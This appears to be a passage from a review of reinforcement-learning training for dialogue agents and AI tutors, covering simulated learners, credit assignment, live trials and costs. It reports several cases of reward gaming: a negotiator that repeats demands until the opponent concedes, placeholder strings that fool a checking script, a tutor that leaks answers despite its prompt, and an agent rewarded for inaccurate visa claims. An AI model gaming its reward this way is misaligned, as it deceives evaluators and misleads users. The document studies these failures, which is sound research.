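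The test also restarted from the real conversation before each message, so it doesn't show whether a simulated pupil stays realistic over twenty turns, or whether it responds as the real pupil would have if the tutor had explained instead of asking. Duan and colleagues leave complete simulated conversations to future work.

### A topic policy that learned from a formula

A simulated learner doesn't have to produce language during training. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, trained a small policy that picks which subtopic to teach on each turn, and so determines how many turns each subtopic gets. A language model first breaks the learner's request into subtopics and marks which ones depend on others. Once the policy has picked a subtopic, another language model asks the question and judges the answer.

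Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. A formula simulated the learner's answers. Each subtopic v has a hidden threshold kᵥ, and after n interactions the probability of a good answer is n / kᵥ, capped at 1. The probability is zero if the learner hasn't mastered the prerequisites. The policy earns 10 points when the learner masters the whole subject and loses 0.1 on every other turn, with a limit of 100 turns. Varying the subjects, thresholds and prior knowledge kept the policy from memorising a single course.

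On ten new subjects, the policy brought 93.3% of simulated learners to full mastery when it received the formula's right-or-wrong signal directly. In the conversational test, the language model Qwen2.5-14B played the learners by turning that signal into sentences, which the tutor's language model then interpreted. Success fell to 78% with one 7-billion-parameter tutor and 82% with another. Gemini 3 Flash, which chose the topics itself, succeeded in 23.3% of attempts, compared with 28.3% when topics were chosen at random.

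Gemini reached 100% when it received the hidden thresholds, so its difficulty was keeping track of the learner rather than following the course. That supports giving the tracking to a separate component. But the comparison favours the small policy, which had trained on the formula that governed the test learners, while Gemini had not. The drop from 93% to about 80% measures the loss from turning answers into language and back. Tio and colleagues tested no human learners, so it doesn't measure the difference between the formula and real people, who can forget a topic or understand part of one before mastering its prerequisites.

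### Twenty teaching prompts, first in simulation and then with pupils

In *Learning to Prompt*, Chang, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a policy in simulation and then with Dutch high-school pupils. Their policy is a router, a small network that picks one of 20 teaching prompts for a whole conversation. For example, the "Coach" prompt has the tutor give step-by-step support with plenty of praise, while "Feynman" has the tutor ask the pupil to teach it the subject. A language model then follows the chosen prompt without further training.

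The reward is calculated from GPT-5-mini's answers to 14 yes-or-no questions about each finished conversation. Chang and colleagues weighted each answer according to how well it matched experts' ratings of 138 sessions. Justifying or correcting a mistake raises the score most. Sending more than three substantial messages also raises it, while showing curiosity lowers it. The score therefore roughly measures how good a session was, not learning.

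For the simulation, the researchers used real chats to model three types of pupil, from motivated to unmotivated. They also inserted random hidden instructions, such as "ignore the question" or "give a wrong answer", to make the language model less wordy and predictable. Over 390 simulated scenarios, the router scored 0.694, compared with 0.647 for a fixed prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and 0.64 for the tutoring company's own prompt. Both differences were statistically significant.

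The live test ran in March and April 2026. Chang and colleagues trained the router in simulation for a shorter period, randomly assigned pupils to the router or the company's prompt, and updated the router with each day's conversations. The router used its top-ranked prompt 80% of the time and otherwise sampled one according to its probabilities. The analysis covers 656 conversations with 359 pupils.

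| Outcome | Router | Company's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.565 | 0.569 |
| Pupils went on to exercises, all router conversations | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Same, when the router used its preferred prompt | 19.1% | 19.6% |
| Same, when the router drew a prompt at random | 28.1% | 19.6% |

None of these differences is significant, so the clear lead in simulation did not appear with real pupils. The 28.1% comes only from the small share of conversations in which the router was exploring. The router's published confidence in its preferred prompts was 7% to 9%, and an even choice among 20 prompts would give 5%, so its choices in those conversations were probably close to random. Pupils in that group also had the lowest accuracy on the exercises, though this difference wasn't significant either.

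Among conversations of at least five turns, those with the router were about three turns shorter (p = 0.007), which Chang and colleagues interpret as greater efficiency. Across all conversations, the difference was not significant (p = 0.63). Limiting the comparison to longer conversations after pupils were assigned weakens it, because the router may have affected which conversations reached five turns. A shorter conversation may also mean that the pupil gave up.

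The router's preferred teaching style for mathematics also changed, from "Feynman" in simulation to "Coach" with real pupils. "Coach" averaged 0.622, compared with 0.558 for "Feynman". The router favoured the two prompts at different times, so part of that gap may come from differences between the pupils or topics. Even so, a team that had frozen the simulated policy would have kept "Feynman" for mathematics.

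This experiment tests only half of the layered design. The router receives the topic and the school subject but no user state, and it chooses a prompt once per conversation. Unless the router is exploring, two pupils who open the same topic on the same day get the same prompt, even if one is confident and the other is lost. The weak live result is therefore evidence about choosing a teaching style by subject, not about adapting to a pupil.

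### Live trials of a policy with a user state

Two trials with real pupils included a user state. Ruan and colleagues trained their policy on children aged about 9 to 12, before ChatGPT existed. The policy received eight features, including the child's pre-test score, maths anxiety, failed attempts and the tone of the last message. It then chose between a direct hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement and a simple acknowledgement. The software sent a matching reply that people had written in advance.

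The children with the guide improved by 0.84 points out of 8 on average, compared with 0.44 for the control group, but the difference wasn't significant. Those with the lowest initial scores seemed to benefit most, but that result wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The control version had no story or guide, so even a clear difference couldn't have shown the effect of the policy alone.

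The trial also shows why learning from real users is slow. The algorithm updated the policy after every ten children, and in a group that small, a few strong pupils with little room to improve could make good teaching look useless. After 28 updates the policy still hadn't settled. Ruan and colleagues then used the records to produce the cloned policy described above, tested it on 35 new children, and again found no significant overall gain. That policy relied almost entirely on the child's pre-test score and anxiety, and hardly adapted to the conversation. The other six features together changed the probability of any action by less than one percentage point.

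*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run during a five-month Python course in Taipei. The user state is a belief over three hidden quantities: the student's starting performance, highest attainable performance and learning speed. The system updates this belief using a language model's count of the serious attempts in the student's code, which excludes changes such as corrected spacing, and a rating of how productively the student uses the chatbot. To set the difficulty of the next exercise, the policy simulates many possible sequences of exercises and picks the one with the best predicted result.

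Chung and colleagues randomly assigned students to this policy or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard, with the same chatbot in both groups. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the policy scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with earlier Python experience gained almost nothing. Both groups completed about the same number of exercises, but students with the policy spent more time on them.

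Adak and colleagues found that only 10 of 88 tutoring studies directly measured human learning. By that standard, this trial is strong evidence that acting on an estimated user state can help people learn. But its policy chose the next exercise, not the kind of reply, and the trial compared it with a fixed sequence rather than a simpler adaptive rule. Chung and colleagues also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching instructions and found no significant effect on exam results or engagement. Neither trial tested a policy that uses a user state to choose each reply for a language model to write, and that combination still appears untested with real users.

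## Training the language model itself, and how the results compare

In the live trials, the replies were either fixed or written by a language model whose weights never changed. End-to-end training changes those weights, so the outcome of a conversation can affect any word of a later reply, and nobody has to list the possible actions first. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues doubted that this could teach an agent long-term strategy, because credit for an outcome has to be divided among so many choices and because the agent may stop writing normal language.

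### Six hundred choices or ten

Policy gradient methods, such as the one Deng and colleagues used for their planner, make each choice more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. If every word counts as a choice, the average update is

E[ Σₜ Σⱼ Rₜⱼ · ∇ log p(wₜⱼ | cₜ, earlier words of the reply) ]

Here cₜ is the conversation before turn t, and wₜⱼ is the j-th word of the agent's reply. The term ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the weights so that this word becomes more likely. Rₜⱼ is the discounted reward from that point on, minus a baseline such as the average reward, so that only better-than-usual results count as good. The alternative that Zhao and colleagues proposed has a single choice per turn, the action code z:

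E[ Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log p(zₜ | cₜ) ]

With T turns of U words, the first formula spreads credit over T × U choices and the second over T. For ten turns of 60 words, that is 600 choices versus 10. If a pupil solves the problem because of a good question on turn 3, the word-level update also rewards every word in the other nine turns. These accidental rewards cancel out over many conversations, but if each choice adds a similar amount of random noise, the word-level method needs roughly 60 times as many conversations to average it out.

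The second objection is that word-level updates can make the language worse, because they change the same weights that produce grammatical sentences, while the reward usually measures only the outcome. With action codes, reinforcement learning changes only the part of the network that picks the code and leaves the decoder that writes the reply unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on two tasks. In DealOrNoDeal, two parties divide objects such as hats and balls. In MultiWoz, an assistant provides information about trains and other services. The table includes perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts what people wrote, so lower is better.

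| Task and method | Result after training | Perplexity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, word by word | Reward 7.61 | 5.23 → 8.23 |
| Negotiation, action codes | Reward 7.27 | 5.35 → 6.14 |
| Information, word by word | 79.1% success | 3.98 → 17.11 |
| Information, action codes | 79.2% success | 4.05 → 5.22 |

The two methods reached similar scores, but the word-level models did so by exploiting the test. The word-level negotiator learned to repeat its demand for the hat and the ball until the simulated opponent gave in. Its number of different replies across all the test scenarios fell from 109 to five, while that of the negotiator with action codes increased from 58 to 202. In the information task, the word-level model produced strings of placeholders for train numbers and days, which satisfied the script that checked whether a reply contained the requested facts.

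Two features of the experiment made drift more likely. The models were small recurrent networks that had learned all their English from fewer than 5,805 dialogues in one task and 8,438 in the other. In the information task, the software also used the user's recorded messages whatever the model wrote, so an unintelligible reply could not confuse the user.

### Why both objections are weaker now

A large pretrained model is already nearly certain about most words in a sentence, and a nearly certain choice adds little noise. Suppose that in a reply of 60 words, 55 have a probability of 99% and the other five are even choices between two words. Each of the 55 adds only about 4% as much variance as an even choice, measured at the model's output. The reply is then about as noisy as seven even choices, so ten turns amount to roughly 70 choices instead of 600, which is still more than ten but much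 closer to it.

Engineers usually limit drift with a penalty. Training then maximises

expected return − β · KL(trained model ‖ original model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows when the trained model gives high probability to text that is unlikely under the original model. A string of train placeholders would be very unlikely under the original model, so it would incur a large penalty. The penalty is much less effective against shortcuts in fluent language, such as a tutor stating the answer, because a general-purpose model tends to do that anyway.

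A third remedy assigns credit by turn while still training every word. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train two estimators alongside the language model. One estimates the value Q of a complete reply a in the conversation s, and the other estimates the value V of the conversation before the reply:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · V(s′)

V(s) ≈ the average of Q(s, a) over replies that the current model would write

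The difference Q − V is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a reply was than the model's usual reply at that point. Training then makes every token in the reply more or less likely according to that advantage. Suppose a good question on turn 2 has a Q-value of 0.45, an idle remark on turn 6 has a Q-value of 0.10, and the usual reply is worth 0.20 on both turns. The question's tokens get an advantage of +0.25 and the remark's tokens get −0.10, even though both replies belong to the same successful conversation.

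Value estimates now pass back through ten turns instead of 600 tokens. The estimators can also learn from old conversations, and the language model can practise new replies against them without a user. Zhou and colleagues report that their method needed about a hundredth as much interaction as earlier methods that learn only from fresh conversations. They tested it on language tasks with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

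### Does finer credit help?

In *ATPO*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test using medical dialogue. They gave an assistant part of a patient's case and let it question a simulated patient. It had to choose a diagnosis or other answer from a list within eight turns. They trained models of three sizes, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each on three sets of cases. Every method in the table started from the same imitation-trained models, and the figures are averages over the nine combinations of model and test set.

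| How training assigned credit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 42.8% |
| Learned value for every token | 47.0% |
| Learned value for every turn | 47.4% |
| One score for the whole conversation | 48.8% |
| Branching conversations | 51.2% |
| Branching where the value is most uncertain (ATPO) | 52.3% |

Replacing token values with turn values made almost no difference. Turn values did better in five of the nine combinations, worse in three and the same in one, and most of the gaps were within the variation between runs. A single score for the whole conversation, the crudest kind of credit, beat learned turn values in eight of the nine, so an inaccurate estimate for each turn can be worse than no estimate.

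Branching beat the single score in all nine combinations. The software lets the assistant try two replies at the same point, continues both conversations to the end and compares the outcomes, which measures the value of a reply more directly. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, since a tree with two branches at every turn can produce more than a hundred endings per case, compared with 32 conversations for the single-score method. The full ATPO method performed about as well with a simulated patient that it hadn't trained with.

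### Choosing from 128 codes or 152,000 tokens

Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison between words and action codes in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*. They trained agents that discuss images, either in the role of a character or as a personal assistant. In the latent-action version, a policy picks one of 128 learned codes before each token, and a language model with fixed weights generates the token from the code and the preceding text. The token-level version chooses each token directly from a vocabulary of about 152,000.

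The two versions used the same base models, reward functions and reinforcement learning algorithms. A judge model scored each reply and a reference reply, and the result is the ratio of the two scores. Latent actions raised this ratio by 0.04 on average, which Li and colleagues report as 4%. Latent actions did better in 29 of 32 comparisons across two model sizes, four algorithms and four test sets.

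The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the latent-action version also trained its codes on 14 million images with a billion tokens of text, and on a much larger collection of plain text. In one test without the plain text, its lead over the token-level version fell from 0.062 to 0.034. The lead was also smaller with a larger model, averaging 0.056 with 3 billion parameters and 0.024 with 7 billion. This fits the idea that better pretrained models benefit less from a compact set of actions, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

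This result also can't confirm the argument about T × U. The policy picks one code per token, so a reply of 200 tokens still contains 200 choices, each from a shorter list. The tests scored single replies, not the outcome of a long conversation. The codes have no known meaning, and neither version has an explicit user state.

### A tutor trained on whole conversations

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used token-level training to teach Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to tutor another open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used 10,000 mathematics problems that the pupil could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. Each conversation had at most 16 messages.

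After each conversation, the software asks the pupil for a full solution eight times, with the conversation still in its prompt. The share of correct answers is the solving reward. A judge model then checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its messages were short, natural and helpful. It makes each check twice, and the conversation passes only if all four verdicts are positive. The total reward is

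r = share of correct answers − λ, if the conversation fails the check

r = share of correct answers, if it passes

The penalty λ determines whether giving the answer away is worthwhile. Suppose a pupil gets the problem right eight times out of eight after being told the answer, and five times out of eight after only hints. The reward is then 1 − λ for telling and 0.625 for hinting, so telling is the better strategy for any λ below 0.375. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained separate tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems, using a judge from another model family to measure how often the tutors leaked the solution.

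| Tutor | Rise in the pupil's success rate, in points | Conversations that leak the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 38.7 | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, Google's tutoring model | 4.3 | 0.9% |

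Without the penalty, the tutor told pupils the answer in nine conversations out of ten, even though its prompt forbade this and training included a separate, small penalty for drifting from the original model. With the penalty at λ = 1.5, it gave away the answer far less often than the untrained model and still nearly doubled the pupil's improvement. The comparison models are now old, but training clearly improved the tutor over its own starting point.

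The penalty controls leaking imprecisely. Tutors trained with λ = 1.0 and 1.25 leaked more often, at 18.4% and 15.1%, than the one trained with 0.75. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a tutoring framework, lists a similar problem, unstable training on several objectives, among the main obstacles for such tutors, along with simulated pupils that are hard to control and rewards that under-specify good teaching. Macina and colleagues avoid having to balance objectives in this way by changing how they measure learning, so that telling pupils the answer no longer raises the reward.

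Training mostly preserved the model's general abilities here. One of the trained tutors scored 73.6% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 75.4% before training. A copy trained only to imitate approved conversations scored 66.0%.

Training improved the tutor's replies but not its diagnosis of the pupil. On MathTutorBench, a separate test, a scoring model rated the untrained tutor's guidance above a human teacher's 37% of the time, compared with 57% for the tutor trained with λ = 1.25. But the tutor's score for locating a pupil's mistake fell from 0.39 to 0.35. The reward never tested diagnosis directly, and apparently a tutor could increase it by asking better questions and giving better hints in general. A layered tutor can have the same weakness. The 25 numbers in Nam and colleagues' design also omit what the mistake is, though an engineer can add a feature for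 it.

All these pupils were copies of one language model, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues point out that nobody has checked the results with real students.

### A model of the pupil inside the reward

End-to-end training can use an estimate of the user without giving it to the tutor model. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used the estimate in the reward in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. At each point in a recorded conversation, they collected four possible replies, one from the human tutor and three from language models. The knowledge-tracing model described earlier predicted how likely the pupil was to answer correctly after each reply, and GPT-4o rated the reply's teaching quality. Each reply's score was the average of the two.

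They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of replies whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without simulating the rest of the conversation. The knowledge-tracing model predicted that pupils would answer correctly 65% of the time after the trained tutor's replies, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for human tutors. The trained tutor and GPT-4o had almost the same teaching scores, at 9.37 and 9.40 out of 10.

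The 65% comes from the same model that supplied the reward, so it mainly shows that training reached its target. That model's estimates fall when a tutor asks a harder question, as an earlier example showed, so a tutor can score well by asking easier ones. The teaching score may not fully prevent this. Training also credits a tutor's message only for its effect on the pupil's next message, so a difficult question that helps three turns later would look like a mistake.

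*StudentSim* (2026) trains a chess tutor and shows that how the simulated student is made can also matter. Each training example starts from a student's recorded wrong move. The tutor gives advice, a simulated student makes a new move, and a chess engine measures the improvement. Experts rated the tutor higher on accuracy, guidance and personalisation when the simulated student had learned from real students' records than when GPT-5.4 played the student. The tutor trained with the records-based student also did better than a tutor without reinforcement learning. Each example covers only one piece of advice, and the simulator represents students in general, not the individual who made the mistake.

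### Separate credit for strategy and wording

CSTPO, which Ma and colleagues published in September 2026, lies between the layered design and plain end-to-end training. One language model writes a strategy label and then a reply that fits it, and training adjusts both. Each task has its own separately trained model, with 8 labels for emotional support, 13 for persuading someone to donate and 6 for bargaining.

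The method estimates two values during training. V(x) is the expected return in situation x before the model picks a strategy, and U(x, k) is the expected return after it has picked strategy k but before it has chosen the words. If Q(x, k, u) is the expected return once the wording u is fixed as well, then

Q(x, k, u) − V(x) = [U(x, k) − V(x)] + [Q(x, k, u) − U(x, k)]

The first bracket is the credit for the strategy and the second is the credit for the wording. In the earlier example, "encourage" leads to success 70% of the time with specific praise and 30% with "You can do it!", or 50% on average. If the situation is worth 0.45, choosing to encourage gets +0.05 with either wording. Specific praise then gets another +0.20, and "You can do it!" gets −0.20. A method with a single credit would assign −0.15 to both the "encourage" label and the wording when the reply is "You can do it!", which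 would discourage the strategy even though it was a good choice.

The true Q-value of a reply is unknown, so the software estimates it from outcomes. At selected points in a simulated conversation, it restores the same saved user and tries two strategies with two wordings each. One of these four continuations is the original conversation. The software computes the credit for a strategy from the average return of its two wordings, which reduces the influence of one lucky sentence. It computes the credit for the original wording from the original conversation's return alone. At all other turns, it uses that return for both credits, which differ only in their baselines, V and U.

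Persuasion and bargaining have two branching points per conversation, so this takes seven simulated continuations for each starting situation. Emotional support has four and takes thirteen. The extra conversations train the value estimates and improve how credit is assigned to the strategy, but the language model's weights change only in response to its own choices in the original conversation.

### What the user state contributes

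In CSTPO, the simulator, Cog-Sim, supplies the user state only to the value estimator, not to the language model that writes the replies.

This can help even a model that never receives the state. Suppose two potential donors both write "Tell me more," but one has an 80% chance of donating and the other has a 20% chance. Without the user state, the estimator can only give both a value of 0.5, so if both donate, the agent's replies get the same credit of 0.5. With the state, the reply to the first donor gets 0.2 and the reply to the second gets 0.8, so the model learns more from the conversation in which its words probably mattered.

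This benefit depends on having an accurate user state. A simulator can supply one because the simulated user is generated from it, but no such record exists for a real person. A team training on real conversations would again need a state extractor, which would introduce errors.

Ma and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B, first to imitate human dialogues and conversations by GPT-5.5, and then with CSTPO. The final return runs from 0 to 1. In emotional support, it combines a judge model's ratings of how much the user's mood improved and how feasible the user's plan is. In persuasion, it is the share of users who make a firm commitment to donate. In bargaining, it measures how close the final price is to the buyer's target, with 0 for no deal. Each figure comes from 100 test situations.

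| System | Emotional support | Persuasion | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 0.539 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| After imitation | 0.582 | 0.420 | 0.440 |
| CSTPO with one shared value estimate | 0.549 | 0.380 | 0.389 |
| CSTPO without the user state | 0.605 | 0.440 | 0.477 |
| CSTPO | 0.624 | 0.460 | 0.491 |
| GPT-5.5, direct replies | 0.601 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| GPT-5.5 with the PPDPP planner | 0.585 | 0.430 | 0.489 |

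Assigning credit separately made a larger difference than including the user state. With one shared value estimate, reinforcement learning left the model worse than imitation alone on all three tasks. Removing the user state lowered scores by only 0.014 to 0.020 and left between half and three quarters of the gain over imitation. In persuasion, the difference was two conversations out of 100. The gaps are similar when averaged over the last 50 training steps, which makes a small real benefit from the user state more likely, but Ma and colleagues report no significance test.

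The method also raised the return after imitation with an 8-billion-parameter model, from 0.494 to 0.555 in emotional support, from 0.350 to 0.410 in persuasion and from 0.321 to 0.435 in bargaining.

The 14-billion-parameter model slightly outscored GPT-5.5's direct replies on all three tasks. CSTPO had an advantage in that comparison because it was trained with the simulator used in the test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also ran the simulated users and judged the outcomes in both training and testing. Five graduate students compared the conversations without knowing which system had produced them. Of 27 comparisons with three GPT-5.5 systems, 13 significantly favoured CSTPO, mostly for identifying the user's problem, comforting and persuading. Three significantly favoured a GPT-5.5 system, two of them for more natural language. One possible reason is that CSTPO has no penalty for drifting from the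 original model, but a smaller model may also just write less naturally than GPT-5.5.

Training changed which strategies the model used. In emotional support, the share of questions fell by 6 percentage points and the share of affirmation and reassurance rose by 9.5. That fits the simulator's rules, which don't let a request for information change a user's beliefs or intentions. In bargaining, though, the model asked for and gave information more often after training.

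The published examples also show that the reward doesn't account for whether the agent's claims are accurate. One emotional-support conversation got full marks after the agent assured an American graduate that they qualified for a British working-holiday visa, because the judge rated only the user's mood and plan. Ma and colleagues call the visa claims overconfident and say they need checking.

### A planner on top of a strong model

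The last row of the table suggests that a layered agent built today may not benefit from a planner that helped an older model. In 2023, PPDPP, the planner from Deng and colleagues, made ChatGPT more successful at emotional support. With GPT-5.5 as the generator, PPDPP scored lower than direct replies in emotional support (0.585 versus 0.601) and persuasion (0.430 versus 0.450), and slightly higher in bargaining (0.489 versus 0.484).

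With 100 conversations, these gaps are too small to show that the planner does harm, but there is also no sign of the clear benefit it had with ChatGPT. Five other ways of adding a planning step to GPT-5.5 did no better overall, and none of the six beat direct replies on more than one task. One of them, which asks the model to consult an imagined expert first, had the best score in emotional support, at 0.632, but did worse than direct replies on the other two tasks.

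One explanation is that GPT-5.5 already chooses strategies at least as well as a small planner that picks from a short list, so the planner's instruction can only restrict it. If so, the planner should have helped the weaker Qwen3-14B more, but the results don't clearly show this. With the planner, Qwen3-14B scored 0.540 in emotional support against 0.539 for direct replies, 0.350 against 0.390 in persuasion, and 0.375 against 0.353 in bargaining. The simulator and the scoring also differed from the 2023 experiment, and the team that ran the new comparison was testing its own rival method.

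PPDPP also has no user state. It reads the conversation, as GPT-5.5 does, so it has no information that the generator lacks. A planner might still help if it tracked something that a language model handles badly. Tio and colleagues' topic policy may be an example. It tracked a learner's progress better than Gemini 3 Flash did, though it had trained on the formula behind the simulated learners.

### What each comparison varied

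Measuring what the user state contributes would require training three agents with the same simulator, reward and base model. The first would use a user state to choose among a set of actions, the second would use the full conversation to choose among the same actions, and the third would generate every token itself. None of the comparisons below does this. Only the comparison of CSTPO with and without the user state varies the state alone, and there the state helps train the agent but is not used when the agent talks to anyone.

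| Comparison | What differed | Result | Does it isolate the user state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues: layered tutor or prompted Claude | User state, trained policy and prompt | Layered tutor better on the training problem, about equal on new ones | No, several things changed together |
| Zhao and colleagues: action codes or words | Kind of action, and which weights training changed | Similar scores, much less drift with codes | No, neither agent has one |
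| Li and colleagues: latent actions or tokens | Kind of action, extra modules and extra training data | Latent actions better by 0.04 | No, neither agent has one |
| Cao and colleagues: values per turn or per token | How training assigns credit | Turn values better in 5 of 9 cases | No, neither agent has one |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues: tutors with different λ | Penalty for poor teaching | Fewer leaked answers, smaller gains in solving | No, no tutor has one |
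| Ma and colleagues: GPT-5.5 with or without PPDPP | Separate planner | Worse on two tasks, better on one, all by small margins | No, the planner reads the conversation |
| Ma and colleagues: CSTPO with or without the user state | Input to the value estimator | Better by 0.014 to 0.020 with the state | Yes, but only as an aid to training |

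## What each design costs to train and to run

Nam and colleagues recommend their layered design partly because it needs less computing power than end-to-end training. Whether it also saves money depends on four costs: producing conversations; labelling them with states, actions and rewards; updating the weights of the policy or language model; and running the finished agent for users turn by turn. A small policy makes updating the weights very cheap, but it doesn't reduce the cost of producing or labelling conversations, and it can make each turn more expensive to run.

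### What the published figures cover

The A100 in the table is a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia makes for data centres, and the number of gigabytes is its memory.

| System | Hardware | Training time | Not included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues: tutor with 25 numbers | No GPU needed | Not reported | Claude's work in writing 5,500 conversations and labelling every turn |
| Li and colleagues: Dialogue Action Tokens | One A100, 40 GB | Under 10 minutes | Self-cloning, 10,000 practice conversations and GPT-3.5's scores for them |
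| Li and colleagues: latent actions for discussing images | Four A100s, 80 GB | 1.08 times that of token-level training, no hours given | Learning the 128 codes from 14 million images and a large amount of text |
| Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues: end-to-end tutor | Four A100s, 80 GB | About 48 hours, or $400 | Trial runs and other penalty settings |
| Ma and colleagues: strategy and wording trained together | Two A100s, 80 GB | 250 to 300 steps per task, no hours given | Simulated users and judging by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, example dialogues by GPT-5.5 |

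The layered tutor's largest training cost was probably labelling. For each pupil message, Claude answered 22 questions to fill in the state, and a language model extracted the pupil's answer. Each tutor turn also needed an action label. If the 5,500 conversations average ten turns, and the labeller reads 1,500 tokens of conversation at a typical turn, labelling takes about 4,000 input tokens per turn once the questions and examples in the prompts are included, or 220 million in total. That is $220 at an illustrative price of $1 per million input tokens. Writing the conversations adds about $80 if each has 3,000 tokens and output costs $5 per million. The data would then cost about $300, while training the policy costs almost nothing.

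The ten minutes for Dialogue Action Tokens are also a small part of the total. At $2 per GPU-hour, they cost about 33 cents. But two language models had to write 60,000 replies for the 10,000 three-round practice conversations, which would take 100 minutes even at a tenth of a second per reply. For a second task, in which the steered model tried to talk another model into giving harmful answers, Li and colleagues collected 120,000 conversations.

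The $400 for the end-to-end tutor covers much more. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues assume $2 per GPU-hour, so four GPUs for 48 hours cost $384. They ran the simulated pupil and the judge themselves, using open models with compressed weights, so they needed no paid web service. The run covered about a fifth of their 10,000 problems, with eight conversations per problem. That is roughly 16,000 conversations at 2.5 cents each, including testing and judging. At the same rate, a full pass through the problems would cost about $2,000. Their results also include ten tutors trained with different penalties and settings, so all the runs together cost around $4,000.

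Most of the time in this kind of training probably goes into generating text. With latent actions, Li and colleagues needed 1.13 times as long as token-level training to generate replies and 0.86 times as long to update the policy. The total was 1.08 times as long, which implies that generation took about four fifths of the token-level time. Giving the agent fewer actions to choose from therefore saves little time if it still has to write new replies throughout training. Nam and colleagues avoided generating replies during training by using a fixed set of records. An end-to-end model can also learn from fixed data, as did the tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on pairs of replies.

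Simulating users can also be expensive even when the hardware is modest. Ma and colleagues used only two GPUs, but training took 32,500 simulated conversations and continuations for emotional support, 21,000 for persuasion and 17,500 for bargaining. DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user in all 71,000 and judged each outcome three times. If they averaged five turns, with 4,000 input tokens per turn for the simulator, the total would be 1.4 billion input tokens. At $1 per million, that would cost $1,400, enough to rent both GPUs for about two weeks.

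### Why one layered turn can cost three times as much

An end-to-end tutor reads the conversation once per turn. A layered tutor reads it twice, first to extract the state and then to write the reply. Suppose the conversation so far has 1,500 tokens, the extractor's questions have 600, and the reply prompt has 800 tokens of examples. The input is then

(1,500 + 600) + (1,500 + 800) = 4,400 tokens

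compared with 1,500 for one end-to-end call. The policy between the two calls adds almost nothing. The extractor's answers are also output, which providers usually price higher than input. At five times the price, 100 tokens of answers would cost as much as 500 tokens of input.

A developer can remove much of the extra cost. The extractor could be a smaller model that costs a tenth as much per token. Instead of rereading the whole conversation, it could also update the previous state from the latest messages, using perhaps 800 tokens, including the questions. Updating works well for features such as running counts, but a mistake in one turn's state can carry over to later turns. The figures below give each turn's cost as the number of full-price input tokens that would cost the same.

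| Arrangement | Cost per turn | Extra over end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, one call | 1,500 | 0 |
| Layered, as above | 4,400 | 2,900 |
| Layered, state updated turn by turn | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| Layered, small extractor | 2,510 | 1,010 |
| Layered, small extractor and turn-by-turn updates | 2,380 | 880 |
| The same, without examples in the reply prompt | 1,580 | 80 |

The last row would suit a generator that can carry out an action when given only the action's name. In the test by Ambati and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model could mostly do this.

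Prompt caching lowers the cost of both designs. The provider stores its computations for the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. Suppose stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and only 150 of the 1,500 conversation tokens are new. The end-to-end call then costs the equivalent of 285 tokens. The layered turn costs 1,430 if the extractor's prompt puts its fixed questions before the conversation and the reply prompt puts its changing examples after it. Caching cuts the layered design's extra cost from 2,900 to 1,145, but raises its total from three times the end-to-end cost to five times.

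Any change to the prompt invalidates the stored computations for everything after it, so the order of the prompt matters. Nam and colleagues' reply prompt names the chosen action before the conversation, so the provider has to process the whole conversation again whenever the action changes. The random examples also change every turn. Dialogue Action Tokens has a similar problem because its two steering vectors come before the conversation and change every turn. The model has to process the conversation once without the vectors, so that the planner can choose them, and then again from the beginning with them.

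Users may notice a delay, since the generator can't start until the extractor and the policy have finished. Latent actions add less delay, and Li and colleagues report 1.13 times the usual response time. End-to-end tutors can also be slow and expensive if they write hidden reasoning before each reply. With output at five times the price of input, 300 tokens of reasoning would cost as much as reading the 1,500-token conversation again.

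### How many conversations it takes to break even

If the layered design is cheaper to train but more expensive to serve, its advantage shrinks with every conversation. The two designs have cost the same after

n = (end-to-end training cost − layered training cost) / (extra serving cost per layered conversation)

Take the $400 training run and a developer who already has labelled records, so that training the small policy costs almost nothing. Suppose a conversation has ten turns with an average history of 1,500 tokens, and both designs pay $1 per million input tokens. Without caching, the layered design then costs an extra 10 × 2,900 tokens per conversation, or $0.029. The break-even point is

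400 / 0.029 ≈ 13,800 conversations

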